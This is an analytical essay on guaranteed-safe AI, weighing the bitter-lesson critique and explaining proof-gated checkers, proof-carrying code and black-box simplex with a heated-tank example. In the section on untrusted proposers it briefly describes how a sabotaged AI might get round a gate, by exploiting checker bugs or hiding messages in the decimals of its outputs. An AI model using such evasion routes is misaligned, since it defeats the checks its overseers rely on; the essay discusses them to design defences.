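Breunig offers Stockfish, the leading chess program since 2020, as a counterexample. Its rival Leela had learned chess by playing itself on a huge scale, starting with only the rules. Stockfish searched faster but judged positions by hand-written criteria. It overtook Leela after its developers replaced these criteria with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. This is a good argument against always building the biggest network. But Stockfish improved when its developers replaced human judgement with learning and kept the search, which is close to what Sutton would have recommended.

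*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) more usefully distinguishes logical representations from the hand labeling they required. It accepts Sutton's history, including in its own field, where linguists tried to translate sentences into logic, but it blames the labeling. The representations were sound and allowed real inference, but the people labeling examples were slow, expensive and inconsistent, and output grew only in proportion to their effort.

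By this account, a formal method could escape the lesson if machines did the writing. Patel suggested to Sutton that once there are millions of AI researchers, whose number grows with computation, it might make sense to have them handcraft specialised solutions. Sutton was unconvinced. He pointed out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human games, improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge, and he asked why anyone would bring in another agent's expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. Ammann disagrees with Sutton here, and his defence of formal methods relies on AI assistants to write the models. Automated writing would remove the annotation problem, but people would still need a way to find out whether the result is true.

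### Do large language models follow the lesson?

Many people have cited the essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton is ambivalent. He told Patel that these models clearly use massive computation, but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. In the 2026 podcast he called language models both a positive and a negative example, because they improved enormously by training on text from the internet, but the supply of that text is finite.

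Sutton now has a commercial interest in this view. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start Oak Lab and build an AI that learns in real time. He has held much the same position for years, though, so the new company is probably not the reason he holds it.

Patel disagrees in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). The Go program AlphaGo started by learning from human games and became superhuman, though the later AlphaZero was better without them. So human data may stop being useful at a large enough scale without having done any harm. Patel also notes that language models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and says they could not have got started without first learning from human text.

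This objection is strong, and Sutton has partly moved towards it. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view in June 2026 that discovery requires a system to test its ideas as well as generate them. The test might be whether a move gives checkmate, a program runs successfully or a proof is formally valid. He named AlphaProof, a mathematics system, and Claude Code, a programming tool, as examples of systems that go beyond imitation in this way.

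If Sutton can count language models as both following the bitter lesson and going against it, the line between the two is not very sharp. A world model that a machine drafts from scientific papers would be just as hard to classify.

Sutton's more recent arguments bear on world models more directly than the 2019 essay does. He and his former student Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so every agent has to rely on approximations that "will be severe". Javed adds in the Sequoia Capital episode that a simulator built by people improves only when people notice a mistake. He wants agents to learn their own models and correct them continually. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is mostly computation, while knowledge of the physical world has to come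 from experience. By this distinction, finding the proof in a proof-gated design is mostly computation, but writing the world model requires knowledge that comes from experience.

### Average performance and the worst case

Sutton's examples all compare systems by their overall performance. A chess program is scored on games won, and a speech recogniser on the share of words it gets right. Sutton asks only that general methods find "good approximations". A safety guarantee, however, has to cover the worst case that the world model allows, and a system that performs better on average can easily perform worse in its worst case.

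Brooks's stop sign can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Two sign readers each see 10,000 signs. The learned one makes 10 mistakes, one of which is reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The hand-built one fails to recognise 500 signs, but it slows the car down whenever it is unsure and never confuses the two kinds of sign. The learned reader is 50 times better by the usual measure, but only the hand-built reader meets the requirement that the car must never speed through a stop sign. An attacker who knows which pieces of tape fool the learned reader can widen this difference by causing that one mistake at every junction.

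A long record of better averages therefore cannot show that learned systems will also provide better guarantees. Sutton's four cases did not test that.

They are still relevant, because the example assumed that the hand-built reader never confuses the signs. Somebody would have to write a rule for telling red from white at dusk, in rain and on faded paint, and Brooks himself says that the relation between the colour of a pixel and the colour of an object is very complex. Hand-written vision programs did this kind of thing badly. A worst-case standard also allows fewer errors than an average one. A speech recogniser that misses one word in twenty may still be useful, but a proof could be worthless if its world model leaves out one dangerous situation in twenty. Caution can make up for some ignorance, as when the car slows down for signs it cannot read, but few people may buy a car that slows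 down for 500 signs in 10,000.

Computation can produce worst-case guarantees when the model is exact. If a chess program finds a forced checkmate in five moves, the result holds against every reply the opponent can make, and a faster computer can find longer forced checkmates. This works because the rules of chess describe the game completely and fit on a few pages. A model of a street would have to cover space, objects and other agents, which Sutton lists among the things too complex to build in by hand.

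## How is this history used against provable safety, and by whom?

People often argue against provable safety by citing the failure of symbolic AI, but few seem to have written the argument down. For *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann gathered objections from private conversations, social media and published work, and named Hatfield-Dodds's talk and a long post by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds never mentions expert systems, Cyc or the bitter lesson in the talk. Dickson's main arguments are about the physical world and the lack of working examples.

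### A software tester's objections

These objections come from somebody who works with formal verification and likes it. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million programmers use. The programmer states a property that should always hold, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and the library tries random inputs to find one that violates it. Hypothesis can also use an automated solver to try to verify the program.

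Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: properties, specification, implementation and reality. For a sorting program, one property is that the list's length stays the same. The specification is that the program returns the same items in ascending order. The implementation is the code, and reality is what happens when a physical computer runs it. The gaps between these levels cause trouble for every formal method. Proofs can connect the first three levels, but they reach reality only through a model of the computer and its surroundings.

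Hatfield-Dodds supports a portfolio of safety approaches that includes formal verification, and objects to papers that promise too much from it. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds recalls attending the workshop where the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI took shape. The organisers offered co-authorship, but Hatfield-Dodds did not believe the paper's core claims and is not among its authors.

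Besides citing the size of neural networks and the gaps in biology, Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk to a plan to build AI tools that write verified software rather than build generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software would outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and argues that the restriction to tools would not last. Somebody would use a few lines of code to turn the tool into an agent, by asking it in a loop which action is best and having it write the answer as commands for a robot.

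Omohundro, replying under the same post, sees this danger as a reason to use gatekeepers. If the robot accepts only commands that come with a valid proof, it does not matter how easily somebody can add a loop. That seems right for a robot that has a gatekeeper, but the person who adds the loop can choose a robot without one. His answer therefore depends on fitting gatekeepers to nearly every dangerous machine, including those whose owners do not want them.

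Hatfield-Dodds comes closest to the bitter lesson when doubting explicit software. But that doubt is a judgement about how well two kinds of program perform, and the talk includes no history to support it.

The later comment is harsher. It describes guaranteed safe AI as "vaporware" and calls for a demonstration project instead of more papers and posts. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and funders, including the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), were already paying for projects that would serve as tests. That was a reasonable defence at the time, but it gets weaker each year without a demonstration.

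### Dickson's missing examples

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024, points out that no existing DNA synthesis machine comes with a guarantee that nobody can use it to make smallpox, and that drones come without proofs that they cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no new danger. Dickson therefore argues that if they were remotely practical, several real examples should come to mind.

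Much of the rest of Dickson's argument is about the difference between software and physical events. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but Dickson notes that their guarantee covered only the program's internal design. Nobody proved that the lander would land, or that a short circuit or a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. A proof about a physical process would also need detailed measurements of its starting conditions. The owner of a certified machine would still have to confirm that it matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects.

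Ammann has partial answers. A model doesn't need exact starting measurements if it only has to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, although Ammann grants that people would also need to trust the hardware. On the lander, Ammann accepts that verified systems are simpler than those the programme has to verify, and relies on AI to help extend verification to those.

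Dickson doubts that AI's help will come in time. AI will probably get better at finding proofs, but many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people write the model and the specification. If overcoming them takes a superintelligent AI, the guarantees would arrive after the danger they were meant to prevent. Because this objection is about timing, it would hold even if every expert system had succeeded.

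Ammann also quotes the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who says safety in an open world "cannot be proved" because a proof would need a perfect measure of what the system does not know. This is a serious problem for a guarantee that an AI will cause no harm of any kind. It matters less for a gatekeeper that compares DNA sequences with a list, because the gatekeeper can refuse everything it does not recognise.

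Another critic, a commenter who had spent part of a PhD on programs that write programs, broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds and asked Ammann how anybody would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that allows everything people might really do, and possibly more. In case the answer was to use AI only for tasks where such models exist, the commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks make up. Ammann partly concedes the point, writing in the post that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

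### An argument that people mostly repeat

Ammann's post illustrates the objections with nine quotations, eight from Dickson and one from Dietterich. None mentions Cyc, expert systems or the bitter lesson. Ammann says of the bitter lesson only that people often take it to mean that symbolic approaches are doomed, and doesn't name anyone who holds this view.

The comparison also appears in online discussions. One forum commenter, who had worked close to machine learning on and off since the nineties, complained that papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, were reminiscent of Cyc. Another replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had criticised Cyc for years, and the commenter largely accepted the correction. The complaint was about mathematical theories of alignment, though, not machines that require a proof before they act.

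People seem to report the historical argument more often than they make it in writing. It may still be correct, and researchers may not bother to publish what their colleagues already believe. But it is hard to answer fairly, because whoever replies has to decide how strong to make it. "Symbolic AI already failed" could mean that people cannot write down enough knowledge, which would be a problem for the world model. It could also mean that hand-made programs always end up weaker than learned ones, which would be a problem for adoption even if the world model were perfect.

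Worden rules out neural networks for the world model and wants it to cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, which is very close to what Lenat's staff spent four decades attempting. The historical argument applies most strongly to this version of provable safety, whether or not any prominent critic has applied it there.

### Ammann's answer to the bitter lesson

Ammann replies that the lesson counts against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of learning and search. The reply takes up only a few sentences of a longer passage about whether AI can make formal modelling practical soon enough. Ammann reads the lesson as favouring anything that improves when many processors work in parallel. AI systems that help with modelling and verification improve in this way, so on this reading the lesson supports the programme's tools, even though they produce symbols.

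Ammann concedes that people would have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than they have in the past, and describes how AI tools would help. An AI assistant would draft parts of a model when an expert asked, suggest changes to existing parts, and look for consequences of the model that are likely to surprise the expert. Suppose a model of a water network implies that a pump can run at full power with its outlet closed. An engineer who sees this will realise that the model is missing something, without having had to think of it beforehand.

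Ammann compares this with the assistants programmers already use, and cites a system called WorldCoder as early evidence that AI can write such models. Other AI systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses and weigh them against one another. The assistants would be narrow systems trained in the modelling language, and human experts would direct them and audit the finished models. Ammann acknowledges that technical problems remain and that the assistants need more training data.

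This is a mostly fair reading of Sutton, who counts Deep Blue among the successes even though it searched through explicit chess positions. The weaker part is the human audit, which more processors do not speed up. Suppose an AI had written all of Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions, and auditors needed one minute for each. An auditor working 1,600 hours a year would check 96,000, so the job would take about 310 person-years, compared with the 2,000 or so that people spent on Cyc. That is a big saving, but a model ten times as large would still need ten times as much auditing.

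Ammann's answer therefore works best for models that stay small or can be checked mostly automatically. It also does not address Sutton's own objection that knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience, because an assistant that learned from papers would pass on their contents.

*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* defends the programme differently, arguing that symbols are becoming less important as the engine of AI and more important as an interface between AI and people. If every car at a junction drove itself, the cars could coordinate without traffic lights, but a pedestrian could not inspect their internal models and would still need a signal to know when to cross. Similarly, people need written requirements that they can debate, check and enforce, however the AI works internally.

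By that account, expert systems lost as engines, and we can infer little from their defeat about symbols as an interface. This helps the case for a symbolic safety specification more than for a symbolic world model, because the verifier has to calculate with the world model, not just display it. The same paper warns that if a model treats two different situations as one, reasoning cannot recover the difference.

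### The same evidence from two starting points

Read as a forecast, the historical argument begins with how often similar projects succeeded. A forecaster then adjusts for what is known about this one. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the project will succeed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the project will fail.

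The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the programme succeeds if, within ten years, a proof-gated system is in regular use on a large electricity grid and outside experts have approved its world model. Ammann considers grids a good fit for the approach. One forecaster groups the programme with hand-built knowledge bases and assumes one in twenty of those reached their goal, which gives odds of success of 1 to 19. A colleague groups it with verified engineering systems and assumes half of those did, which gives odds of 1 to 1.

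Both then learn that a team using AI assistants has modelled one regional grid, and that a year of measurements stayed within the limits the model allowed. They agree that this had a 60 percent chance if the programme will succeed and a 15 percent chance if it will fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4.

- Starting from knowledge bases: 1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or a probability of 4/23, about 17 percent.
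- Starting from verified engineering: 1/1 × 4 = 4/1, or a probability of 4/5, which is 80 percent.

They have seen the same result and agree on how strong it is, but one still expects the programme to fail. The table adds two other cases and uses the assumption that five years without any such result would be four times as likely if the programme is going to fail as if it is going to succeed.

| What the forecasters learn | Likelihood ratio | Starting from knowledge bases | Starting from verified engineering |
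|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| One grid modelled successfully | 4 | 17% | 80% |
| Two independent successes | 16 | 46% | 94% |
| Five years without a success | 1/4 | 1% | 20% |

Two successes count in full as evidence only if they are independent. If the same team modelled both grids with the same software, the second result would be less surprising and should change the estimates less.

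A forecaster can use both classes. One who gives 70 percent weight to knowledge bases and 30 percent to verified engineering starts with a probability of 18.5 percent (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50). After one successful grid model, this rises to about 48 percent. The success is also evidence about which class fits, and the weight on knowledge bases drops from 70 percent to about 52 percent because success is less likely in that class.

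### What should move each estimate

A forecaster who has Cyc in mind would learn most from how much effort the second and third models take. Cyc's developers had already entered a great deal of general knowledge, but they still had to add more and build a new interface for the Cleveland Clinic. If modelling a second grid took a tenth of the effort of the first, and modelling a water network took even less, the project would no longer look much like Cyc. Another impressive model that took just as long to write would be weaker evidence.

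A forecaster who compares provable safety to verified engineering should watch for accidents in which the certificate was valid but the world model was wrong. Even one would matter a great deal if the model had left out something ordinary, such as a maintenance crew switching off a sensor. The forecaster should also check what earlier projects verified. Ammann's precedents include seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and a DARPA programme. Both concern software, so they are little help in estimating how often formal models of physical systems have succeeded.

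The starting rates are also uncertain. R1, a hand-built knowledge base, saved Digital Equipment millions, and a forecaster who counts narrow systems like it will get a success rate much higher than one in twenty. For verification, a success rate based on published projects will probably be too high, because teams that abandon a project may never publish anything about it.

The right class also depends on the proposal. A gatekeeper with a list of permitted DNA sequences resembles ordinary verified software, while Worden's model of the physical, social and mental worlds is much closer to Cyc. In the comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the approach as feasible, and about powerful AI in general when they defend it as important, while allowing that these are often different people. Still, a reader who takes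 the probability of success from the first group and the benefits from the second will expect too much.

The missing examples that Dickson points to are also evidence, but how strong they are depends on why they are missing. Suppose three possibilities start out equally likely: proofs for things like DNA machines have been practical for years, they have become practical only now that AI can do much of the work, or they are still impractical. If the chance of seeing no example by 2024 is 10 percent in the first case, 90 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third, the absence of examples changes the probabilities of the three cases to 5, 45 and 50 percent. On these numbers, it is very unlikely that such proofs have been practical for years, but the missing examples barely help distinguish "practical now" from "still impractical".

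ARIA is betting that formal methods are now practical, at least for software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a call for projects under the agency's Safeguarded AI programme. The call says that formal methods used to be too slow and needed too much expertise to apply widely, but that AI is good at the search-heavy work that made them hard to use. It adds that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a machine checks the proofs.

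Keystone, a project funded through the call, aims to build software for running language models that is proven, for example, to keep customers' queries separate when they share a chip. A working product would show that AI had made this kind of proof practical. It would be much weaker evidence against Dickson, whose examples were DNA machines and drones.

### Experience, taste and loyalty

There is little evidence of how many machine learning researchers doubt provable safety because of symbolic AI. *Expert Survey*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked 53 specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. Each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas. If everyone had rated 20, each area would have had about ten ratings, so one or two enthusiasts could change its rank. An expert might also give a low tractability score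 because of Cyc, gaps in biological knowledge or the work a proof requires, and the score would not show which.

The sample is also a problem, because specialists in reliability and security may not think like machine learning researchers in general. A survey of formal methods experts would be even less suitable for this purpose. They know the most about how much work proofs take, but they chose to work on proofs, and their answers could not show what people in another field believe or why.

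Without good surveys, we can still ask what would change a sceptic's mind. Sceptics whose doubts come from experience should reconsider when the conditions behind that experience change. The trading firm Jane Street is a good example. In a June 2026 blog post, Yaron Minsky says he told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in formal methods. It made exceptions for special cases, notably hardware design, but otherwise thought the cost too high. The post cites seL4, which took 25 person-years to verify.

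Jane Street changed its mind because of AI agents that write code, and it is now building a formal methods team. The agents make proofs easier to write and let more programmers use the tools. They also produce a lot of code that somebody has to check, and a proof system gives the agents precise feedback on their mistakes. Jane Street's post still says that models need human help with complicated proofs, and hiring a team is a bet on future results. But the firm had given a reason for its doubt, and it reconsidered when that reason weakened.

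Research taste, a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising, is harder to examine. It often comes from years of watching similar ideas fail. The forum commenter who noticed a smell of Cyc was expressing this kind of taste. Such a reaction may reflect real knowledge, just as MYCIN's experts could treat patients without being able to state their rules. But until somebody says which feature made Cyc fail, nobody can check whether a proof-gated machine shares it.

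A sceptic motivated by group loyalty would reject formal methods because of who works on them, and demonstrations would make little difference. Hatfield-Dodds has said which result would be persuasive and has built verification into a testing tool, so does not fit this description. Dickson argues from a lack of examples, so a few real proofs about physical machines would count against that argument.

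Omohundro suspects something closer to group habit. In the reply under Ammann's post, Omohundro says that computer scientists have favoured "sloppy" design ever since Alan Turing proved properties of a program in 1949. Omohundro blames a 1979 article by three leading computer scientists arguing against formal verification for setting the field back by decades. Omohundro is also arguing from history, but draws the opposite lesson, that software is insecure because the sceptics won.

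Blaming a dislike of mathematics has the same weakness as the crude version of the bitter lesson, because it counts only the cases that fit. Such a dislike can hardly explain why Jane Street decided against full verification. The firm relied heavily on type systems, which let a compiler reject whole classes of faulty programs, and its programmers wanted more of them. Yet full verification seemed too expensive even for the most critical software.

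Habit may matter more from now on. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification vastly cheaper and suspects that culture will soon hold it back more than technology does. If so, programmers who still refuse to write proofs will no longer be able to point to seL4's budget, and they may have no other good reason when a program has a clear specification. There would still be reason to doubt that a proof can cover a drone in bad weather, because cheaper proofs do not make the model of the weather more accurate.

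## How does a proof-gated system work?

A proof-gated design separates proposing an action from permitting it. A learned system, the proposer, suggests actions. A much smaller program, the checker, lets an action through only if it arrives with a valid proof of safety. One round goes like this:

1. The proposer receives a task, the safety specification and the current state of whatever it controls.
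2. It outputs an action or a program, together with a proof that this meets the specification according to the world model.
3. The checker tests every line of the proof.
4. If all the lines are valid, the action takes effect. If one line fails, or no proof arrives in time, the system refuses the action or switches to a safe fallback.

### A heated tank

Imagine a neural network that controls the heater of a factory's water tank. Its task is to keep the water hot as cheaply as possible, and the specification is that the water must never be hotter than 80 °C. Once a minute the network chooses a heater setting *u*, the number of degrees by which the heater will warm the water in that minute. The highest setting is 3. The tank also loses heat to the room, and the amount varies with draughts and the weather. Engineers have found that the loss *w* is always between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees a minute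 while the water is hot. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the water is now at temperature *T*, the world model is

next temperature = *T* + *u* − *w*, with 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 3 and 0.5 ≤ *w* ≤ 1.5

A setting is safe if the next temperature is at most 80 for every loss the model allows. The water ends up hottest when the loss is smallest, so it is enough to check a loss of 0.5:

*T* + *u* − 0.5 ≤ 80, which means *u* ≤ 80.5 − *T*

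At 78 degrees, the highest safe setting is therefore 2.5. If the network proposes 2.4, its proof needs three lines. The loss is at least 0.5, according to the world model. So the next temperature is at most 78 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 79.9. 79.9 is less than 80. The checker accepts the proof and the heater comes on.

Now suppose the network proposes 2.8, with a proof that starts by assuming a loss of at least 1 degree. That may have been true on nearly every day in its training data, and it would keep the water at or below 79.8. The arithmetic is correct, but the checker rejects the assumption because it is not in the world model and does not follow from it. No other proof would work either, since a loss of 0.5, which the world model allows, would take the water to 80.3. The assumption may well be true today, but the gate still blocks the proposal, and the factory gets slightly cooler water than it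 could have had.

A gate for this tank could work out the inequality without the network. Requiring the network to supply a proof is worthwhile when the safety argument is hard to find, as it is for most programs.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. In the 1990s some users wanted to run their own small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can bring down the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program in the kernel attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy.

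The kernel uses the program itself to compute the exact statement that must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. A supplier therefore cannot substitute a proof of something easier. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer match it. The kernel will accept an altered program only if it is also safe. It can do all this without identifying the program's author.

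Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, short programs that examine each piece of incoming network traffic and decide whether an application should receive it. Under the policy, a filter could read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would stop. Once the kernel had checked a filter's proof, it could run the filter at full speed. The filters ran about ten times as fast as the standard kind, which an interpreter checked as they ran. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on a busy network, one filter had saved as much time as its proof took to check.

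A filter that threw away every packet would have passed, because the policy did not require filters to pick the right packets. Likewise, a tank controller that never turned on the heater would pass the temperature test. A proof that a program is safe is not evidence that it does its job, so someone still has to test whether it is useful.

Necula and Lee (1998), in *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, applied the method to software agents from untrusted sources. Tegmark and Omohundro later applied it to code supplied by an AI and extended the checks to physical devices. They thought the method could now go far beyond its original uses because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to write. In their scheme, the AI may write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". It may also help people notice requirements missing from the specification.

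Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to stop a drone, a robot or a DNA machine from acting until the hardware has checked its proof. A graphics processor built this way would run only programs that came with a proof. The hardware would also erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. Much of this does not exist yet, and their paper lists provably compliant hardware and reliable tamper detection among the problems to solve.

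Omohundro's gatekeepers are checkers of this kind. The AI can do any computation, while the gatekeeper's job is simple and takes little computing power. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the ARIA programme, uses "gatekeeper" for something much larger, which includes AI systems that help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train a controller that is easy to verify. The final step is still a simple proof check, but only Omohundro's kind of gatekeeper is simple as a whole.

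The May 2026 version of Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* still separates untrusted search from a trusted checker. But the programme no longer expects timely international agreement on using gatekeepers for powerful AI, and now concentrates on building tools and making society more resilient.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of length 50. A checker only has to confirm that each step in the one string it receives follows a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

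The tank example has the same gap. If the heater has four settings and the network plans an hour ahead, minute by minute, there are 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible plans. Checking one plan takes 60 rounds of adding the heat, subtracting the smallest possible loss and comparing the result with 80. Finding a safe plan is easy, because the heater can stay off, but finding one that also keeps the water hot at the lowest cost may take a long search.

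In Necula and Lee's experiment, their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof. They admitted that the prover was a toy, and it sometimes needed a programmer's help with arithmetic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, so finding one took thousands of times longer, even for programs of at most 47 instructions with no loops.

Searching for a proof becomes much easier when the proof splits into parts that can be solved separately. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, but two separate 20-step halves have only about two million in total. AI systems have also become much better at guessing which steps are worth trying.

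The proofs for the packet filters were only about three times as long as the programs, but a complicated plan might need a proof too long for any computer to read, and other safe plans might have short proofs that nobody finds. The gate refuses any action without a proof, even a safe one. If the proposer is bad at finding proofs, the system refuses more often and gets less done, but it does not become more dangerous, as long as refusing is safe.

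### Why the proposer can be untrusted

A heater setting of 2.4 has the same effect on the water whether it came from a neural network, an engineer or a roll of dice. The gate can therefore check the setting without anyone knowing why the network produced it. Even if a saboteur had trained the network, the gate would block any setting that would overheat the tank, as long as the world model was right. The network could still leave the water cold or run up the electricity bill, because the specification does not forbid either.

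This argument assumes that the network can affect the world only through the gate. But a proof is a file from an untrusted source, and it might be built to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The network might also send a message to another machine in the last decimal places of its heater settings, and an inequality about temperature would not prevent that. Engineers would have to close such routes separately, for example by rounding every setting to the nearest tenth, which would leave much less room for a message.

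### Black-box simplex: keeping a way back

Real heating elements stay hot for a while after they are switched off, but the tank model so far assumes that the water begins to cool immediately. Suppose that in the minute after it has been on, the element releases half as much heat as it did while on, whatever the next setting is. The setting of 2.4 that the gate accepted could bring the water to 79.9 degrees, and the element would then add another 1.2. Even with the heater off, the water could reach 79.9 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 80.6 degrees. The proof was valid, but the world model left out the heat remaining in the element.

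The engineers can add the stored heat to the model, but a gate that checks only the next minute will still make this mistake. The gate has to check whether the system can recover after the proposed action.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex, a design from about twenty years earlier that combines an unverified advanced controller with a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module switches control while the backup can still keep the system safe. For many systems, however, engineers have no straightforward way to build a backup they can prove safe in advance.

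*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. The advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a recovery plan to run after it. The decision module checks whether the command and the plan together will keep the system within its limits from then on, for every disturbance the model allows. If they pass the check, the module carries out the command and stores the plan. If they fail, it discards both and follows the recovery plan it stored earlier. Both controllers can be neural networks and can make mistakes.

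For the tank, the recovery plan can simply be to leave the heater off. Writing *r* for the heat that the element will release in the coming minute, a proposed setting *u* has to satisfy two inequalities:

- After this minute: *T* + *r* + *u* − 0.5 ≤ 80
- After another minute with the heater off: *T* + *r* + 1.5*u* − 1 ≤ 80

The 1.5*u* is the heat from the setting itself plus the half that comes out a minute later, and the 1 is the smallest possible heat loss over two minutes. After those two minutes, the element has no heat left and the water can only cool, so these two checks cover all future times.

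At 78 degrees with a cold element, the highest setting that passes is now 2, and the gate rejects 2.4. Here is how three minutes might go:

| Minute | Water at start | Stored heat | Network proposes | Highest possible temperature | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 79.3, then 79.7 | Accepts |
| 2 | 79.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 80.4 | Rejects, heater stays off |
| 3 | 79.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 79.7, then 79.7 | Accepts |

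The stored plan keeps the water at or below 79.4 in the second minute. A minute later, the network regains control with the same setting that the gate had just rejected.

Mehmood and colleagues prove the system safe by showing that it always has a recovery plan that works. It starts with one, and at each step the decision module either replaces it with another working plan or continues with the old one. Rejecting every new plan would be safe too, so the paper also proves that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

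The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16 fighter jets. The backup used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three jets flew towards the same point, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone. With the decision module, the closest pass was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. Fifteen jets kept at least 1,500.5 feet apart and flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

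If a check takes too long, the decision module uses the stored plan, so slow computing reduces performance, possibly by a lot, but not safety. The laptop simulated a single jet about 55 times faster than real time, so it would simulate fifteen in sequence less than four times faster than real time. The system chose new commands every two seconds, and in that time the laptop could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight for all fifteen. Real jets would need faster code or several processors. The check for the jets also simulated only one future for each plan and did not allow for gusts of wind. A check that did allow for disturbances took about two milliseconds for seven simulated robots, whose motion is much simpler.

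Every use of this design needs a recovery plan that stays safe indefinitely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous. A car could pull over and stop, a drone could land, and aircraft could fly in separate circles until people step in. Leaving the tank's heater off would eventually become unsafe if the water also had to stay above 60 degrees to prevent the growth of bacteria.

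Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. If the tank cools by only 0.3 degrees in a minute with the heater off and the element cold, something has changed. Perhaps a worker has insulated the tank. But the recovery plan relied on the same figure of 0.5. Engineers can guard against this by making the plan work under weaker assumptions. If it must work even when the tank loses no heat, the highest setting at 78 degrees falls from 2 to about 1.3.

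### What people still have to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the tank, the parts are:

| Part | In the tank | Where it comes from | Must people trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Network that chooses heater settings | Learned | Not for safety, only for good performance |
| Proof search | Finds the lines of the safety argument | Searched for, often with a learned guide | No |
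| Checker | Tests each line | Written by people | Yes |
| Specification | The water never exceeds 80 °C | Written by people, perhaps with AI help | Yes |
| World model | Heat loss and heat stored in the element | Written by people here; machines may draft or learn it elsewhere | Yes |
| Fallback | Heater off | Written by people here; can be learned | Yes, unless the gate checks each recovery plan |

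The physical equipment belongs in the trusted base too. If the thermometer can read 0.3 degrees too low, the inequalities need a margin of 0.3, and the highest setting at a reading of 78 falls from 2 to 1.8. If the heater's switch sticks in the on position, the gate has no effect on the heater.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2002), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to make the trusted code for a proof-carrying system as small as possible. They got it below 2,700 lines, few enough for a careful person to read, compared with 36,000 for an earlier system. An investigation of early web browsers that ran Java had found an average of one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the earlier system would contain about twelve security bugs and the new one about one.

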